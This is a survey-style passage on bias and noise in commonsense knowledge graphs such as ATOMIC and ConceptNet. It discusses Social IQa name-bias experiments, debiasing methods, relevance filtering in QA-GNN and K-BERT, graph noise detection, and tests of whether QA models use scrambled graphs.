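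ATOMIC grew out of Event2Mind, a smaller collection by Rashkin, Sap and colleagues (2018). The crowd workers who annotated Event2Mind agreed only moderately (an average kappa of 0.45) on yes-or-no questions, such as whether PersonX had caused an event on purpose. Rashkin and colleagues wrote that they wanted to model "stereotypical intents and reactions". They evidently meant "typical", but their choice of word shows how close this kind of common sense is to stereotyping.

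### What the placeholder prevents and what it leaves in

The placeholder PersonX rules out triples like (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest), because the subject of each triple is an event involving PersonX. Mehrabi and colleagues' search for 329 group words would therefore find little in ATOMIC. Workers could still mention a group in their answers, but the questions gave them little reason to.

Some of ATOMIC's social triples contain harsh judgments of character. Hwang and colleagues, who reused most of these triples in ATOMIC 2020, give "old", "lazy" and "lethargic" as descriptions of someone who "runs out of steam". Nothing in the phrase suggests age or laziness. When a program replaces the placeholder PersonX with a real name, the triple becomes a judgment of that person. Hwang and colleagues checked three ConceptNet relations for prejudiced descriptions, but they did not check these character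 judgments.

An event can also be associated with men or women when its description doesn't mention gender. Rashkin and colleagues extracted events from 772 film scripts, replaced the characters' names with placeholders, and used a model trained on Event2Mind to infer intentions and reactions. Although the model had no information about the characters' gender, women's actions led to more inferences about friends, family, food and sex, while men's led to more about work, achievement, anger and death. The scripts caused this difference by giving men and women different things to do. Still, a language model that already associates cooking with women could associate PersonX with women when it trains on a triple about PersonX cooking.

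Local customs can pass for universal facts in the same way. According to one ATOMIC triple, a person who calls the police needs to dial 911, which is wrong in most countries. In *Toward an Atlas of Cultural Commonsense for Machine Reasoning*, Acharya, Talamadupula and Finlayson (2020) asked people from the United States and India ATOMIC-style questions about six rituals. The Americans said that weddings and funerals last a few hours, while the Indian respondents said that weddings last several days and funeral rites last 13 days. The Indian respondents also mentioned that a bride might have to get to know the groom's family and possibly the groom.

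The survey was a pilot with 77 responses, sometimes only five per ritual in each country. Seventeen respondents gave Tamil as their native language and only seven gave Hindi, so the Indian answers may not represent the country well. The survey still shows why hiring workers from more places would not be enough. If a graph contains both "a few hours" and "several days" as the length of a wedding, a program also needs information about where each answer applies. Acharya and colleagues acknowledged that recording such differences might reinforce stereotypes.

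### From ATOMIC to Social IQa

Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) used ATOMIC's events to create the 37,588 multiple-choice questions in *SocialIQA*, now usually written Social IQa. Workers turned the events into sentences with names, so that "PersonX spills ___ all over the floor" became "Alex spilled food all over the floor". They then added detail, adapted a question based on one of the nine relations, and wrote right and wrong answers. About 15 percent of the questions ask how the reader would describe someone, which corresponds to ATOMIC's character relation.

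Three workers checked each training question, and Sap and colleagues kept only the questions for which a majority chose the same answer. Agreement was good (a kappa of 0.70), but as with the voting in *mCSQA*, this filter would not remove unfair judgments that most workers share.

The best model on Social IQa, a large version of BERT, scored 64.5 percent, compared with 84.4 percent for people. On a separate set of questions, it scored 45.5 percent when shown only the answer choices, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. Models evidently learn something from Social IQa about which answers look right regardless of the situation or question.

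Sap and colleagues found that models did better on other commonsense tests if they were first trained on Social IQa, so the workers' judgments could influence models built for other purposes. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022) tested large language models' social reasoning on 1,954 of the Social IQa questions, where a high score means that the model agrees with the crowd workers.

### Changing the names in the questions

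Social IQa's published examples mostly use names that suit either sex, such as Alex, Kai and Sydney. An, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SODAPOP*, tested the effect of names that suggest a gender and an ethnic group. They trained BERT on Social IQa, chose 50 situations with the question "How would you describe [NAME]?" and inserted 220 names: 50 typical of white Americans, 50 typical of black Americans, 60 Asian and 60 Hispanic.

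The researchers did not decide in advance which stereotypes to look for. A second language model, RoBERTa, produced wrong answers by replacing up to three words of the right one. In one situation, Amanda makes her mother's favourite cake for her birthday, and the right answer is "very considerate". The wrong answers included "quite funny" and "also pregnant". The researchers rated the plausibility of 936 wrong answers by hand, and the average was 1.81 out of 5, so most really were wrong. Combining the names, situations and answers gave 19.2 million questions, each with one right answer and two wrong ones.

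For each word $w$ and name $n$, the success rate $SR(w,n)$ is the share of wrong answers containing $w$ that fooled the model when the question used that name. For two groups of names, $A$ and $B$, the relative difference divides the gap between their average success rates by the mean of the two:

$$RD(w,A,B) = \frac{\overline{SR}_A(w) - \overline{SR}_B(w)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\overline{SR}_A(w) + \overline{SR}_B(w)\big)}$$

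"Violent" had a relative difference of 0.039 between black and white women's names. If the model chose wrong answers containing that word 20 percent of the time on average, the rate would be about 20.4 percent for the black names and 19.6 percent for the white ones. The effect is small, but randomly regrouping the names produced one as large only about once in 100,000 tries. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, even though the researchers compared 443 words.

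"Dead" and "innocent" were also more successful with black women's names, while "outgoing" and "funny" were more successful with white women's. The contrast was clearer in one situation that An and colleagues examined separately, where "vicious", "brutal" and "ruthless" were more successful with black women's names, and "educated", "caring" and "sweet" with white women's. The relative differences were still only 0.06 to 0.07.

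Some of the results don't follow familiar stereotypes. "Married" and "pregnant" were more successful with white men's names than with white women's, while the reverse was true of "college" and "leader". An and colleagues don't explain this. They also compared the model's associations with an earlier survey about how American society sees different groups. For black and white women, the model's ordering matched that of white respondents on 12 of 15 traits and that of black respondents on 9.

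#### De-biased models

An and colleagues repeated the test with four debiasing methods. Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP), which Gonen and Goldberg helped develop, repeatedly uses projection to remove directions that reveal a person's group. SentenceDebias also uses projection. The Dropout method retrains the model while randomly switching off more of its network, and counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) retrains it on text with the words for groups swapped.

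To see whether a model still treated two groups of names differently, the researchers sorted the names into two clusters using only the words' success rates. The table shows how often the clusters matched the groups. Chance would give a little over 50 percent, because either cluster can stand for either group. All the versions shown except Dropout, a general method, were designed to reduce racial bias.

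| Names compared | BERT | INLP | SentenceDebias | Dropout | CDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women, black women | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| White men, black men | 84% | 84% | 84% | 88% | 90% |
| White women, white men | 98% | 98% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Black women, black men | 58% | 86% | 58% | 68% | 54% |
| Black women, Asian women | 64% | 64% | 64% | 72% | 62% |

None of the methods made white and black names harder to tell apart. SentenceDebias left all 16 published comparisons unchanged to two decimal places, so it may hardly have affected the model's answers. The relative difference for "violent" was 0.041 after INLP and 0.036 after CDA. After Dropout, "violent" was no longer among the 15 largest differences, but new words appeared there, such as "rude" for white women.

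#### ATOMIC or the language model?

The association between names and groups must come mainly from BERT's original training, because ATOMIC has placeholders instead of names and none of the 220 names appear in Social IQa's training questions. An and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could predict the gender associated with a name from BERT's internal representation with 85.6 percent accuracy, and that race and ethnicity were predictable too.

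BERT very probably also learned to associate some groups with violence from its original training text, since it could have learned little of this from ATOMIC's events. Social IQa's questions may have contributed indirectly by teaching the model to connect events with judgments of character. To find out how much, researchers could train BERT on multiple-choice questions unrelated to ATOMIC and repeat the test. If the differences between names stayed about the same size, Social IQa would have added little.

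Some of the differences may come from how common the names are rather than from stereotypes. Language models treat common and rare names differently, and names like Lashandra are rarer in text than names like Amanda. This could help explain why the model separated white names from black names more clearly than it separated black names from Asian names. It doesn't explain why "violent" was more successful with black women's names and "outgoing" with white women's.

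### GPT-3 as the author

GPT-3 wrote the ATOMIC-style graph that West and colleagues used to train a smaller model, but it followed examples written by people. Each request for new events included ten examples from a pool of 100 ATOMIC 2020 events, and GPT-3 continued the list. For each event, it then wrote ten inferences for each of seven relations. The researchers estimated that the resulting 6.46 million triples cost about $6,000, compared with about $40,000 for the 609,000 comparable triples in ATOMIC 2020.

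The examples contained assumptions of their own. In one, Lindsay can't look perfect if she can't find any makeup. In another, Lee can't take Ali to the emergency room if Ali has no health insurance, which is a much more likely obstacle in the United States than in many other countries.

West and colleagues replaced the placeholders in the prompts with names because this improved GPT-3's answers, then put the placeholders back. This could hide a bias. If GPT-3 mentioned makeup because the name was Lindsay, the finished triple would present makeup as something anyone needs to look perfect.

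GPT-3's descriptions of people were also repetitive. Its 884,318 triples about character use about 8,000 different descriptions, whereas the 113,096 in ATOMIC 2020 use about 11,000.

#### Why a plausibility filter keeps stereotypes

West and colleagues filtered their graph with the classifier based on 10,000 human judgments, which they call the critic. Discarding only the lowest-scoring fifth of the graph raised the share of entries that people accepted to 88.4 percent, slightly above ATOMIC 2020's 86.8 percent. The critic removed contradictions, such as a man who can't find his shirt and is therefore wearing one, and implausible events, such as having a fire in the bath.

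The workers rated each triple as true "always/often", true "sometimes/likely", far-fetched, or invalid. West and colleagues counted the first two ratings as acceptance. Workers could report prejudiced or offensive content in a separate box, and the instructions gave the claim that homeless people are lazy as an example of prejudice. But the critic learned only from whether workers had accepted a triple. If a worker rated a triple "sometimes/likely" and reported it as prejudiced, the critic would still have learned to keep similar ones.

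Filtering for plausibility can increase the share of stereotypes in the graph. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 triples are stereotypes that most people find believable, and 200 others are nonsense. A perfect plausibility filter would remove the nonsense and keep all 20 stereotypes, raising their share from 2 to 2.5 percent. The reports of prejudice could have been used to train a second filter, although the 10,000 judgments may have contained too few such reports.

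### Graphs for more cultures

Newer collections try to correct the Western focus of ATOMIC and similar graphs. CANDLE extracts cultural knowledge from the web, CultureAtlas uses Wikipedia, and Mango draws on language models. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) objected that these collections mostly contain isolated facts, although many customs are sequences of actions, such as the steps from a proposal to a wedding in Indonesia. They had GPT-4o write chains of ATOMIC-style triples about daily life in five countries, which produced 37,363 triples in English and 16,709 in the countries' own languages.

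Two native speakers per country judged samples. The table gives the percentages they approved, with English first and the local language second.

| Country | Specific to the country | Correct | Coherent chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 80.8 / 59.1 | 86.9 / 85.2 | 70.2 / 59.9 |
| Egypt | 56.9 / 13.4 | 89.2 / 82.8 | 96.1 / 89.9 |
| Japan | 72.7 / 55.9 | 88.3 / 83.4 | 42.9 / 63.9 |
| Indonesia | 40.0 / 42.1 | 81.0 / 70.7 | 72.2 / 73.9 |
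| England | 40.0 | 96.6 | 82.9 |

The English versions usually did better, especially for Egypt. Tonga and colleagues think GPT-4o probably had too little training text in the other languages. *Do LLMs exhibit the same commonsense capabilities across languages?* (2025) also found that how well models write sentences that fit common sense differs greatly between English, Dutch, Spanish and Valencian. Reporting bias could be another reason the English versions did better. English texts about Egypt often explain Egyptian customs to foreigners, whereas Egyptians writing for each other have less need to. The local version was also in Modern Standard Arabic, which many countries share.

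Tonga and colleagues report that giving smaller models the chains as examples improved their cultural reasoning and storytelling, and that the English chains helped most. None of their three ratings measures stereotyping. Stereotypes may even score higher for cultural relevance, because a cliché about a country is easy to recognise as specific to it. Researchers could also ask native speakers how many people in their country follow each custom, and whether they would object to seeing it presented as typical.

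## Irrelevant concepts when models answer questions with ConceptNet

Question-answering systems that consult ConceptNet retrieve many concepts irrelevant to the question. Researchers have tried limiting how much an added fact can influence a sentence, scoring each concept for relevance, and cleaning the graph in advance. In experiments published between 2019 and 2023, these methods typically improved scores by one or two percentage points. They do little against stereotypes, because a stereotype about a group can be highly relevant to a question about that group.

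### The subgraph for one question

CommonsenseQA contains 12,102 multiple-choice questions based on ConceptNet, each with five possible answers. One question asks where a revolving door serves as a security measure as well as a convenience for people going both ways. The choices are a bank, a library, a department store, a mall and New York, and the correct answer is a bank.

A system first matches the words of the question and one of the answers to concepts in the graph. Here the matches might be "revolving door", "convenient", "direction", "travel", "security" and "bank". It then looks for concepts that connect them. *QA-GNN* (Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues, 2021) kept every concept on a path of at most two links between any two matched concepts. Its version of ConceptNet had 799,273 concepts and about 2.5 million links.

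The first step from "revolving door" adds little noise. A listing by the Max Planck Institute for Informatics has 17 ConceptNet facts about revolving doors, all of them places or uses. The places include four of the five answers, as well as "hotel california". The links to the four answers are relevant but don't help to choose between them, since each only gives a location. The links are alike because most of the answers to each CommonsenseQA question come from concepts that share a relation with the same starting concept.

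The next step, from the answer to its own neighbours, brings in much more. The entry for the plural, ConceptNet's *en banks*, is short enough to sort by hand. It links "banks" to 51 different English concepts:

| Connection to the question | Concepts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery or security | 6 | robbery, safe, vault |
| Something to steal | 3 | money, coins, dollar |
| Banking, but not security | 33 | mortgage, pens on chains, closed on Sundays |
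| Another meaning of "banks" | 6 | river, hill, Sir Joseph Banks |
| The word itself | 2 | bank, a plural form of bank |
| A group of people | 1 | jew |

Some of these decisions are debatable (banks are also "well lit", which might deter a robber), but even by a generous count, only about ten concepts are relevant to the question. The last row comes from the triple (jew, AtLocation, banks), which is a stereotype as well as a distraction.

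Most of these neighbours would not reach the model, because a concept also has to connect to another word in the question or answer. Some irrelevant concepts still meet this requirement. Yasunaga and colleagues give "holiday" and "river bank" as examples of off-topic concepts in a retrieved subgraph, and "human" and "place" as concepts too general to be informative. "Holiday" could easily enter the subgraph through links to "travel" and to "bank", as in "bank holiday".

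#### Ambiguous words, vague links and hubs

Ambiguity is the most obvious cause. ConceptNet has separate entries for some meanings of a word, such as ConceptNet's *en bank (n, act)* for the flight manoeuvre and ConceptNet's *en bank (n, artifact)* for the building. But the entry for the plain word mixes the meanings, and a system that matches spelling cannot tell which meaning applies. Even "revolving door" is ambiguous. ConceptNet's *en revolving door (n)* gives "revolver", an uncommon name for the door, as a synonym, and the Persian translation listed beside it is a word for the gun. A path from "revolver" through "gun" and "robbery" to "bank" would favour the right answer only by confusing the door with a gun.

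RelatedTo links cause a different problem because they are vague. ConceptNet uses them to link *en doors* to "handle" and "lock", but also to "shotgun shack", a kind of narrow house, and "gut rehab", a kind of renovation. In *Great Truths are Always Simple*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained a model to give each type of path a value, and it usually gave low values to paths with vague links like these.

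Hubs, which are concepts with many links, make the problem worse. ConceptNet's *en mall* lists a ficus, a pizzeria, candy and teenagers among the things found at a mall. A hub enters the subgraph whenever two matched concepts both link to it, however little it has to do with either. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 10 for five matched concepts to 66 for twelve. In Yasunaga and colleagues' experiments, subgraphs averaged 90 concepts for questions with up to ten matched concepts and 160 for questions with more. Allowing paths of three links would have raised the overall average to more than 400.

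### Limiting what an added fact can affect

*K-BERT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "knowledge noise" for the harm done when too many added facts divert a sentence from its meaning. The system looks up the names in a sentence and inserts matching triples next to them. With facts about Apple's chief executive and China's capital, a sentence about Tim Cook visiting Beijing becomes "Tim Cook CEO Apple is visiting Beijing capital China is a City now". An ordinary language model could easily misread this, for example by taking Apple as the visitor.

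K-BERT uses two mechanisms to prevent this. The first, soft positions, numbers the original words as if nothing had been inserted, so "is" still comes directly after "Cook". Inserted words continue the numbering from the name they belong to, so two words can have the same position. The second, a visibility matrix, determines which words can influence each other directly.

For example, the system might add the unhelpful triple (lead, IsA, metal) to the sentence "dog on lead today". The numbers in brackets are soft positions, and a 1 means that the two words are visible to each other.

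| | dog (1) | on (2) | lead (3) | is a (4) | metal (5) | today (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| lead | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| is a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| metal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| today | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

"Metal" can affect "lead" but not "dog". In the model, the matrix $M$ has 0 for each visible pair and $-\infty$ for each hidden one, and K-BERT adds it when computing attention, the weights that determine how much each word draws on the others:

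$$S = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top + M}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

$Q$ and $K$ contain the model's numbers for each word, and $d$ is a scaling factor. The softmax function turns each row into weights that add up to 1 and gives any entry of $-\infty$ a weight of zero.

This protects the other words only from direct influence. BERT processes a sentence in 12 layers, so "lead" can absorb information from "metal" in one layer and pass it to "dog" in the next. If "metal" has a weight of 20 percent in the new representation of "lead", and "lead" then has a weight of 25 percent in that of "dog", "metal" contributes about 5 percent to "dog". Liu and colleagues intended this indirect influence, because a relevant fact about Tim Cook should gradually inform the whole sentence. But K-BERT does not check whether a fact fits the sentence, so "lead" still moves towards the wrong meaning. Liu and colleagues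 left filtering triples by context to future work.

"K-BERT: Enabling Language Representation with Knowledge Graph" tested K-BERT on 12 Chinese-language tasks with encyclopaedic, linguistic and medical graphs, not with ConceptNet. Adding an encyclopaedic graph to Google's BERT raised the F1 score on questions about law from 86.4 to 87.5, but made almost no difference to judging whether reviews were positive. Without the visibility matrix, the same facts made K-BERT do worse than plain BERT on the law questions. Removing the soft positions also lowered its performance. The paper shows these two comparisons only in a chart, without exact figures.

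Bhana and van Zyl (2022), in *Knowledge Graph Fusion for Language Model Fine-tuning*, adapted K-BERT to English and also found that injected facts add noise. They got statistically significant improvements on tasks that depend on knowledge only when they kept the noise low. A modest number of relevant, high-quality facts worked best.

### Scoring each concept for relevance

QA-GNN does judge whether a concept fits. It joins the question and one possible answer into a text $z$, adds the name of a concept $v$ from the subgraph, and has a language model compute a relevance score:

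$$\rho_v = f_{\text{head}}\big(f_{\text{enc}}([\text{text}(z);\, \text{text}(v)])\big)$$

Here $f_{\text{enc}}$ turns the combined text into a vector, and $f_{\text{head}}$ turns the vector into a probability for the concept's name. "Robbery" should get a higher score than "river" in the revolving-door example.

The system keeps the 200 highest-scoring concepts and adds the question itself to the graph as an extra point, linked to the matched concepts. A graph network then updates the vector $h_t$ of each concept $t$ five times, using messages from its neighbours:

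$$h_t^{(\ell+1)} = f_n\Big(\sum_{s} \alpha_{st}\, m_{st}\Big) + h_t^{(\ell)}$$

The message $m_{st}$ carries information from neighbour $s$, including the type of link. Its weight $\alpha_{st}$ depends partly on the relevance scores of both concepts. The network learns in training how much the scores affect the weight, and unlike K-BERT's matrix, they don't block anything by themselves. For questions whose subgraphs have about 90 concepts, the limit of 200 probably removes nothing, so the scores must help mainly through the weights.

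Adding the scores raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA's development set from 75.56 to 76.54 percent, or about 12 more correct answers out of 1,221. This was just over a quarter of QA-GNN's total gain over RoBERTa, its underlying language model, which scored 73.07 percent without a graph. Linking the question to the graph mattered more, as accuracy fell to 74.81 percent without those links.

Yasunaga and colleagues provide stronger evidence for the relevance scores when they divide a separate test set by the number of matched concepts. MHGRN, an earlier system, reads the same graph without scoring relevance.

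| System | Accuracy, up to 10 concepts | Accuracy, more than 10 |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa without a graph | 68.4% | 70.0% |
| MHGRN | 71.5% | 70.1% |
| QA-GNN without relevance scores | 72.8% | 71.5% |
| QA-GNN | 73.4% | 73.5% |

MHGRN gained almost nothing from ConceptNet on questions with large subgraphs. RoBERTa did slightly better on these questions than on the others, so they were evidently not harder. Relevance scores added 2 points on them but only 0.6 points on questions with small subgraphs, as one would expect if irrelevant concepts were the problem.

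Relevance to the topic is still a crude criterion. Another CommonsenseQA question asks what a round brush is an example of if it is not used for hair. "Hair" is closely related to the question but leads to the wrong answer, "hair brush", which RoBERTa chose. QA-GNN chose the correct answer, "art supply". Its attention from the question to "hair" weakened as messages passed through the graph, so message passing, not filtering, corrected the error. QA-GNN still answered a question with a double negative incorrectly.

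These scores are now out of date. In 2021, UnifiedQA, a language model that used no graph but was about 30 times larger than QA-GNN, already scored 79.1 percent on the official CommonsenseQA test, compared with QA-GNN's 76.1 percent. As of December 2026, multiple-choice tests like this one are no longer difficult for the leading language models, which answer the questions without retrieving a subgraph. The experiments are still useful evidence of how irrelevant concepts affect a model that depends on a graph.

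### Choosing facts before injecting them

A fact can also be unhelpful because the language model already encodes it. *Drop Redundant, Shrink Irrelevant* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2021) studied ERNIE and KnowBERT, two models that combine text with facts from Wikidata, a public database of facts about people, places and works. On examples that mentioned frequently discussed entities, the added facts did not always help, and the models sometimes did slightly worse than plain BERT. Performance fell further as the researchers replaced a larger share of entities with ones of a different type.

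Their remedy, selective injection, gives each entity $e$ in a text a probability of receiving facts from the database:

$$P(e) \propto \mathbf{1}\{\mathrm{DF}(e) < 100\} + 0.5 \cdot \max\big(5, \min(|S(e)|, 20)\big)$$

The first term is 1 if the entity appears in fewer than 100 documents and 0 otherwise. $S(e)$ is the set of entities in the same text within six links of it, so the second term favours entities connected to the rest of the text. Entities that the procedure does not select have a 15 percent chance of being included anyway.

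With these settings, the number of such neighbours can affect an entity's value more than its rarity does. An entity with five or fewer, as must be common in short texts, has a value of 3.5 if it is rare and 2.5 if it is frequent. A frequent entity with 20 has a value of 10. The formula therefore favours facts that fit the text at least as much as it excludes familiar ones.

Zhang and colleagues combined selective injection with a penalty during later training. For each batch of examples, the penalty shrinks the weakest direction of variation in the model's internal features, because the researchers expected irrelevant knowledge to end up there. On TACRED, which tests whether a model can identify the relation between two entities, selective injection raised ERNIE's F1 score from 70.09 to 72.61. Adding the penalty raised it only slightly more, to 72.65.

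Adding facts from a graph lowered the average score on GLUE, a set of general language tasks. RoBERTa averaged 86.4 without a graph, and ERNIE, which started from RoBERTa, averaged 84.5. Selective injection raised ERNIE's average to 85.4, and adding the penalty raised it to 86.0, still below RoBERTa's. Zhang and colleagues note that these tasks depend more on language than on facts.

They suggest that the method could also work with ConceptNet, though they didn't test this. The frequency rule would probably need rethinking. ConceptNet is mostly about ordinary things like dogs, doors and money, which appear in far more than 100 documents, so the rule would mark almost the whole graph as redundant. But because of reporting bias, a word can be very common in a model's training text even when the obvious facts about it are rarely stated there.

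Other researchers also select which knowledge to inject. *DKPLM* (2021) injects knowledge only for less common entities, chosen by their frequency, number of neighbours in the graph and importance in the sentence. *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* (2023) cites research that found no positive relationship between the amount of knowledge injected and the quality of the results. By 2025, researchers were developing filters that select knowledge for a particular task without retraining the language model.

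### Detecting noise in the graph itself

Selective injection chooses triples for a particular text, but a false triple is a problem for every text. *GOLD* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for finding such triples. It defines noise as any triple that is untrue, such as (London, IsA, city in France), or unreasonable, such as (hippo, AtLocation, in kitchen). A reasonable triple must be logical and "consistent with cultural norms".

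A language model first turns the words of a triple into vectors. GOLD then checks the triple in two ways. The global check compares it with rules that hold often in the graph. One such rule is that if a painter can do something that painting a house requires, the painter can probably paint a house. This suggests that (painter, IsA, paint house) should have CapableOf as its relation. The local check combines the triples around the subject into one vector and those around the object into another, and measures the distance between the two. The two results add up to a suspicion score for the triple:

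$$\text{suspicion} = G + \lambda L$$

Here $G$ is the result of the global check, $L$ is the distance from the local check, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the local check. During training, GOLD learns to give low scores to the triples in the graph and higher scores to copies in which a random concept replaces the subject or object.

For the main test, Deng and colleagues added 10,240 artificial errors to 102,400 ConceptNet triples. Of the 10,240 triples that the best version of GOLD ranked as most suspicious, 85.9 percent were artificial errors, compared with 78.5 percent for the best earlier method. Without the local check, the figure fell to 59.9 percent. Two OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023, which had not been trained for the task, found only about 27 percent of the errors in a smaller sample.

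The other 1,400 or so suspicious triples came from ConceptNet itself, and the researchers counted them as false alarms because they assumed that graphs made by people "do not contain noise naturally". But Hwang and colleagues found that human raters rejected a noticeable share of ConceptNet's CapableOf triples, so some of GOLD's apparent mistakes may have been real errors in the graph. Asking people to judge a few hundred of them would have shown how many.

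Deng and colleagues also used GOLD to clean the graph that West and colleagues had generated with GPT-3. They trained question-answering models on the original and cleaned versions and tested them on five sets of commonsense questions. Average accuracy rose from 69.3 to 70.3 percent. It rose by 4.2 points on CommonsenseQA and 5.2 on a test about physical objects, but fell on the other three tests, including by 0.7 points on Social IQa, the test most concerned with people.

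### Why a relevant concept can still be a stereotype

Suppose the question is why a client stopped trusting a lawyer, and one of the possible answers is that the lawyer was dishonest. "Dishonest" is clearly relevant here. Both "lawyer" and "dishonest" are matched concepts, and ConceptNet's RelatedTo link between them connects the question directly to that answer. If the question were where the lawyer eats lunch, a relevance filter would probably give "dishonest" a low score, but the stereotype could do little harm there anyway. The filter tends to keep the stereotype in questions like the first, where it could change the answer.

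The language model that computes the scores may have learned the same stereotype from text. If RoBERTa assigns a high probability to the word "dishonest" after a passage about a lawyer, QA-GNN will give that concept a higher relevance score, and the graph network may give more weight to the link. Researchers could check this by replacing "lawyer" with "baker" in the question and seeing whether the score for "dishonest" falls. A drop would show that the relevance filter is itself biased, before the graph network uses the link.

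The triple (jew, AtLocation, banks) shows how a stereotype can pass several different filters. It repeats an old antisemitic association between Jews and banking, and it is the only entry under the heading for things located at banks. It is in version 5.8, so the maintainers' last clean-up did not remove it. It contains no emotional words, so VADER would probably label it neutral. Fact-checking would not help much either, because some Jewish people are in banks at any given time. The triple is objectionable because it singles out one group for something that is true of every large group.

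A noise detector like GOLD would probably not flag the triple, because it has the same form as the harmless one that places teenagers at malls. If the triple were in the training data, GOLD would also have learned to treat it as correct. Because both of its checks rely on patterns, GOLD may be even less likely to flag a stereotype that the graph repeats in several forms. If a graph linked lawyers to "liar", "crook" and "cheat", then "dishonest" would fit well with its neighbours, while "honest" might be flagged as noise. Requiring agreement with cultural norms does not protect against stereotypes that are widely accepted.

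A filter for prejudice would leave "river" and "pens on chains" in the subgraph for the revolving-door question, because they are irrelevant but harmless. A system that needs to exclude both irrelevant and biased facts has to check separately whether a fact helps answer the question and whether it is unfair to a group.

### Removing biased concepts during retrieval

In their ethics statement, Jiang and colleagues suggest filtering out biased concepts while the system extracts a subgraph. They think suitable rules could reduce these concepts' influence, but they don't propose any or test the idea.

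Filtering at this stage has some advantages over deleting triples from the graph. The filter can take the question into account, so it could keep a triple about lawyers and dishonesty for a question about what a joke means, but drop it for one about who stole some money. Developers could also change a rule without rebuilding ConceptNet. Mistakes would affect only the questions for which the filter removed something, whereas Mehrabi and colleagues' filter changed all of COMET's training.

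However, except for slurs, the bias is probably in the links between concepts rather than in the concepts themselves. "Lawyer" and "dishonest" are objectionable only when linked, and a system without the word "dishonest" would struggle with ordinary questions about honesty. A better rule would look for links between a word for a group and an unfavourable description, perhaps starting with the audit's list of 329 targets. It would also need to check paths of two links, because deleting the link from "lawyer" to "dishonest" achieves little if the graph still connects them through "liar".

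Finding the unfavourable descriptions would be harder. A rule based on the audit's imprecise regard classifier would delete many acceptable links. It would also miss (jew, AtLocation, banks) if the classifier did not label being in a bank as unfavourable. Human reviewers could check the links attached to a few hundred group words much more easily than they could check the whole graph, and a system could then apply their decisions during retrieval.

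The effect would also depend on how the system uses the graph. Jiang and colleagues' encoder discards the names of concepts and keeps only the types of links and whether each concept came from the question, the answer or elsewhere. A stereotyping link can still raise an answer's score in that system, but only as any other link of the same type would. Removing it might reduce the stereotype's influence, or might only leave an answer with one fewer path.

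A fair test of a filter for stereotypes would need questions about people in which only the group changes, such as from a lawyer to a baker. Researchers could train the same system without a graph, with full subgraphs, with filtered subgraphs, and with subgraphs that have the same number of links removed at random, then compare how much changing the group affects its answers. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA would be a poor measure of the filter's effect, because scoring every concept in every subgraph changed the result by only about 12 questions in 1,221, and the filter would affect far fewer links.

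## Tests of whether models use the content of the graph

A stereotype in a graph can affect a model only if the model uses that part of the graph. Question-answering systems with graph encoders seem to rely little on which concepts a link connects, and in some experiments they kept their accuracy after researchers scrambled ConceptNet. Models trained directly on ConceptNet's content, however, learn facts from it. None of these experiments measured bias, which can change a great deal while accuracy stays the same.

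### Scrambling the graph

In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) trained two question-answering systems on the original ConceptNet, froze them, and tested them after altering every link in the graph. The systems were MHGRN and a simpler network, RN, which processes paths between concepts. Both used a small version of BERT to encode the question.

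The researchers tried four simple alterations: swapping the relations of randomly chosen links, replacing relations with the least plausible ones, moving one end of each link to an unrelated concept, and deleting all but ten links. They also used reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) to train a program to replace relations with implausible ones while keeping the systems' answers correct. For example, the program changed (print, Antonym, handwritten) to (print, NotDesires, handwritten).

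| Graph used in the test | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BERT alone) | 53.4% | 53.4% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| Original | 56.9% | 57.2% | 66.8% | 68.0% |
| Relations swapped | 53.4% | 53.4% | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| Least plausible relations | 53.4% | 52.2% | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Links moved | 53.4% | 52.2% | 66.6% | 67.0% |
| All but ten links deleted | 52.2% | 51.0% | 66.8% | 67.6% |
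| Learned replacement | 55.2% | 55.5% | 67.3% | 67.7% |

On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, none of the researchers' changes to the graph made much difference. Even when they replaced the encoder's whole output with zeros, the systems scored 64.8 and 66.4 percent, well above BERT alone, so most of the apparent benefit of the graph must have come from something else. Training alongside a graph encoder may have improved the part of the system that processes text. Some of the difference may also be due to chance, since the test has only 500 questions.

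On CommonsenseQA, all four simple alterations removed the benefit, so the systems did depend on the graph's relations and connections there. The learned replacement kept a little over half of the benefit. But the program received feedback on which relations led to correct answers, so it may have found labels that suit the network even though they look absurd to people. Raman and colleagues concluded that these systems don't use a graph as a person would, which is a weaker claim than saying they ignore it.

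#### How different the scrambled graphs were

To measure how much meaning an altered graph had lost, the researchers used a scoring program that estimates how likely a triple is to belong in ConceptNet. They averaged its score $s$ over all the triples $T'$ in the altered graph:

$$\text{ATS} = \frac{1}{|T'|} \sum_{(e_1, r, e_2)\, \in\, T'} s(e_1, r, e_2)$$

The original graph scored about 0.94, and the graphs from the learned replacement scored between 0.25 and 0.32. The graph with nearly all its links deleted scored about 0.93, because the measure does not account for missing triples and the few that remained were genuine.

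Two other measures compare the graphs' structure, one by the number of links each concept has and the other by how often a concept's neighbours link to each other. For each measure, the similarity is $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the distance between the two graphs' lists of values for every concept. Every altered graph scored below 0.16 on links between neighbours and below 0.01 on number of links. These scores exaggerate the change somewhat, because $d$ accumulates over the whole graph. If the values for 10,000 concepts each change by 1, the distance is 100 and the similarity is about 0.01.

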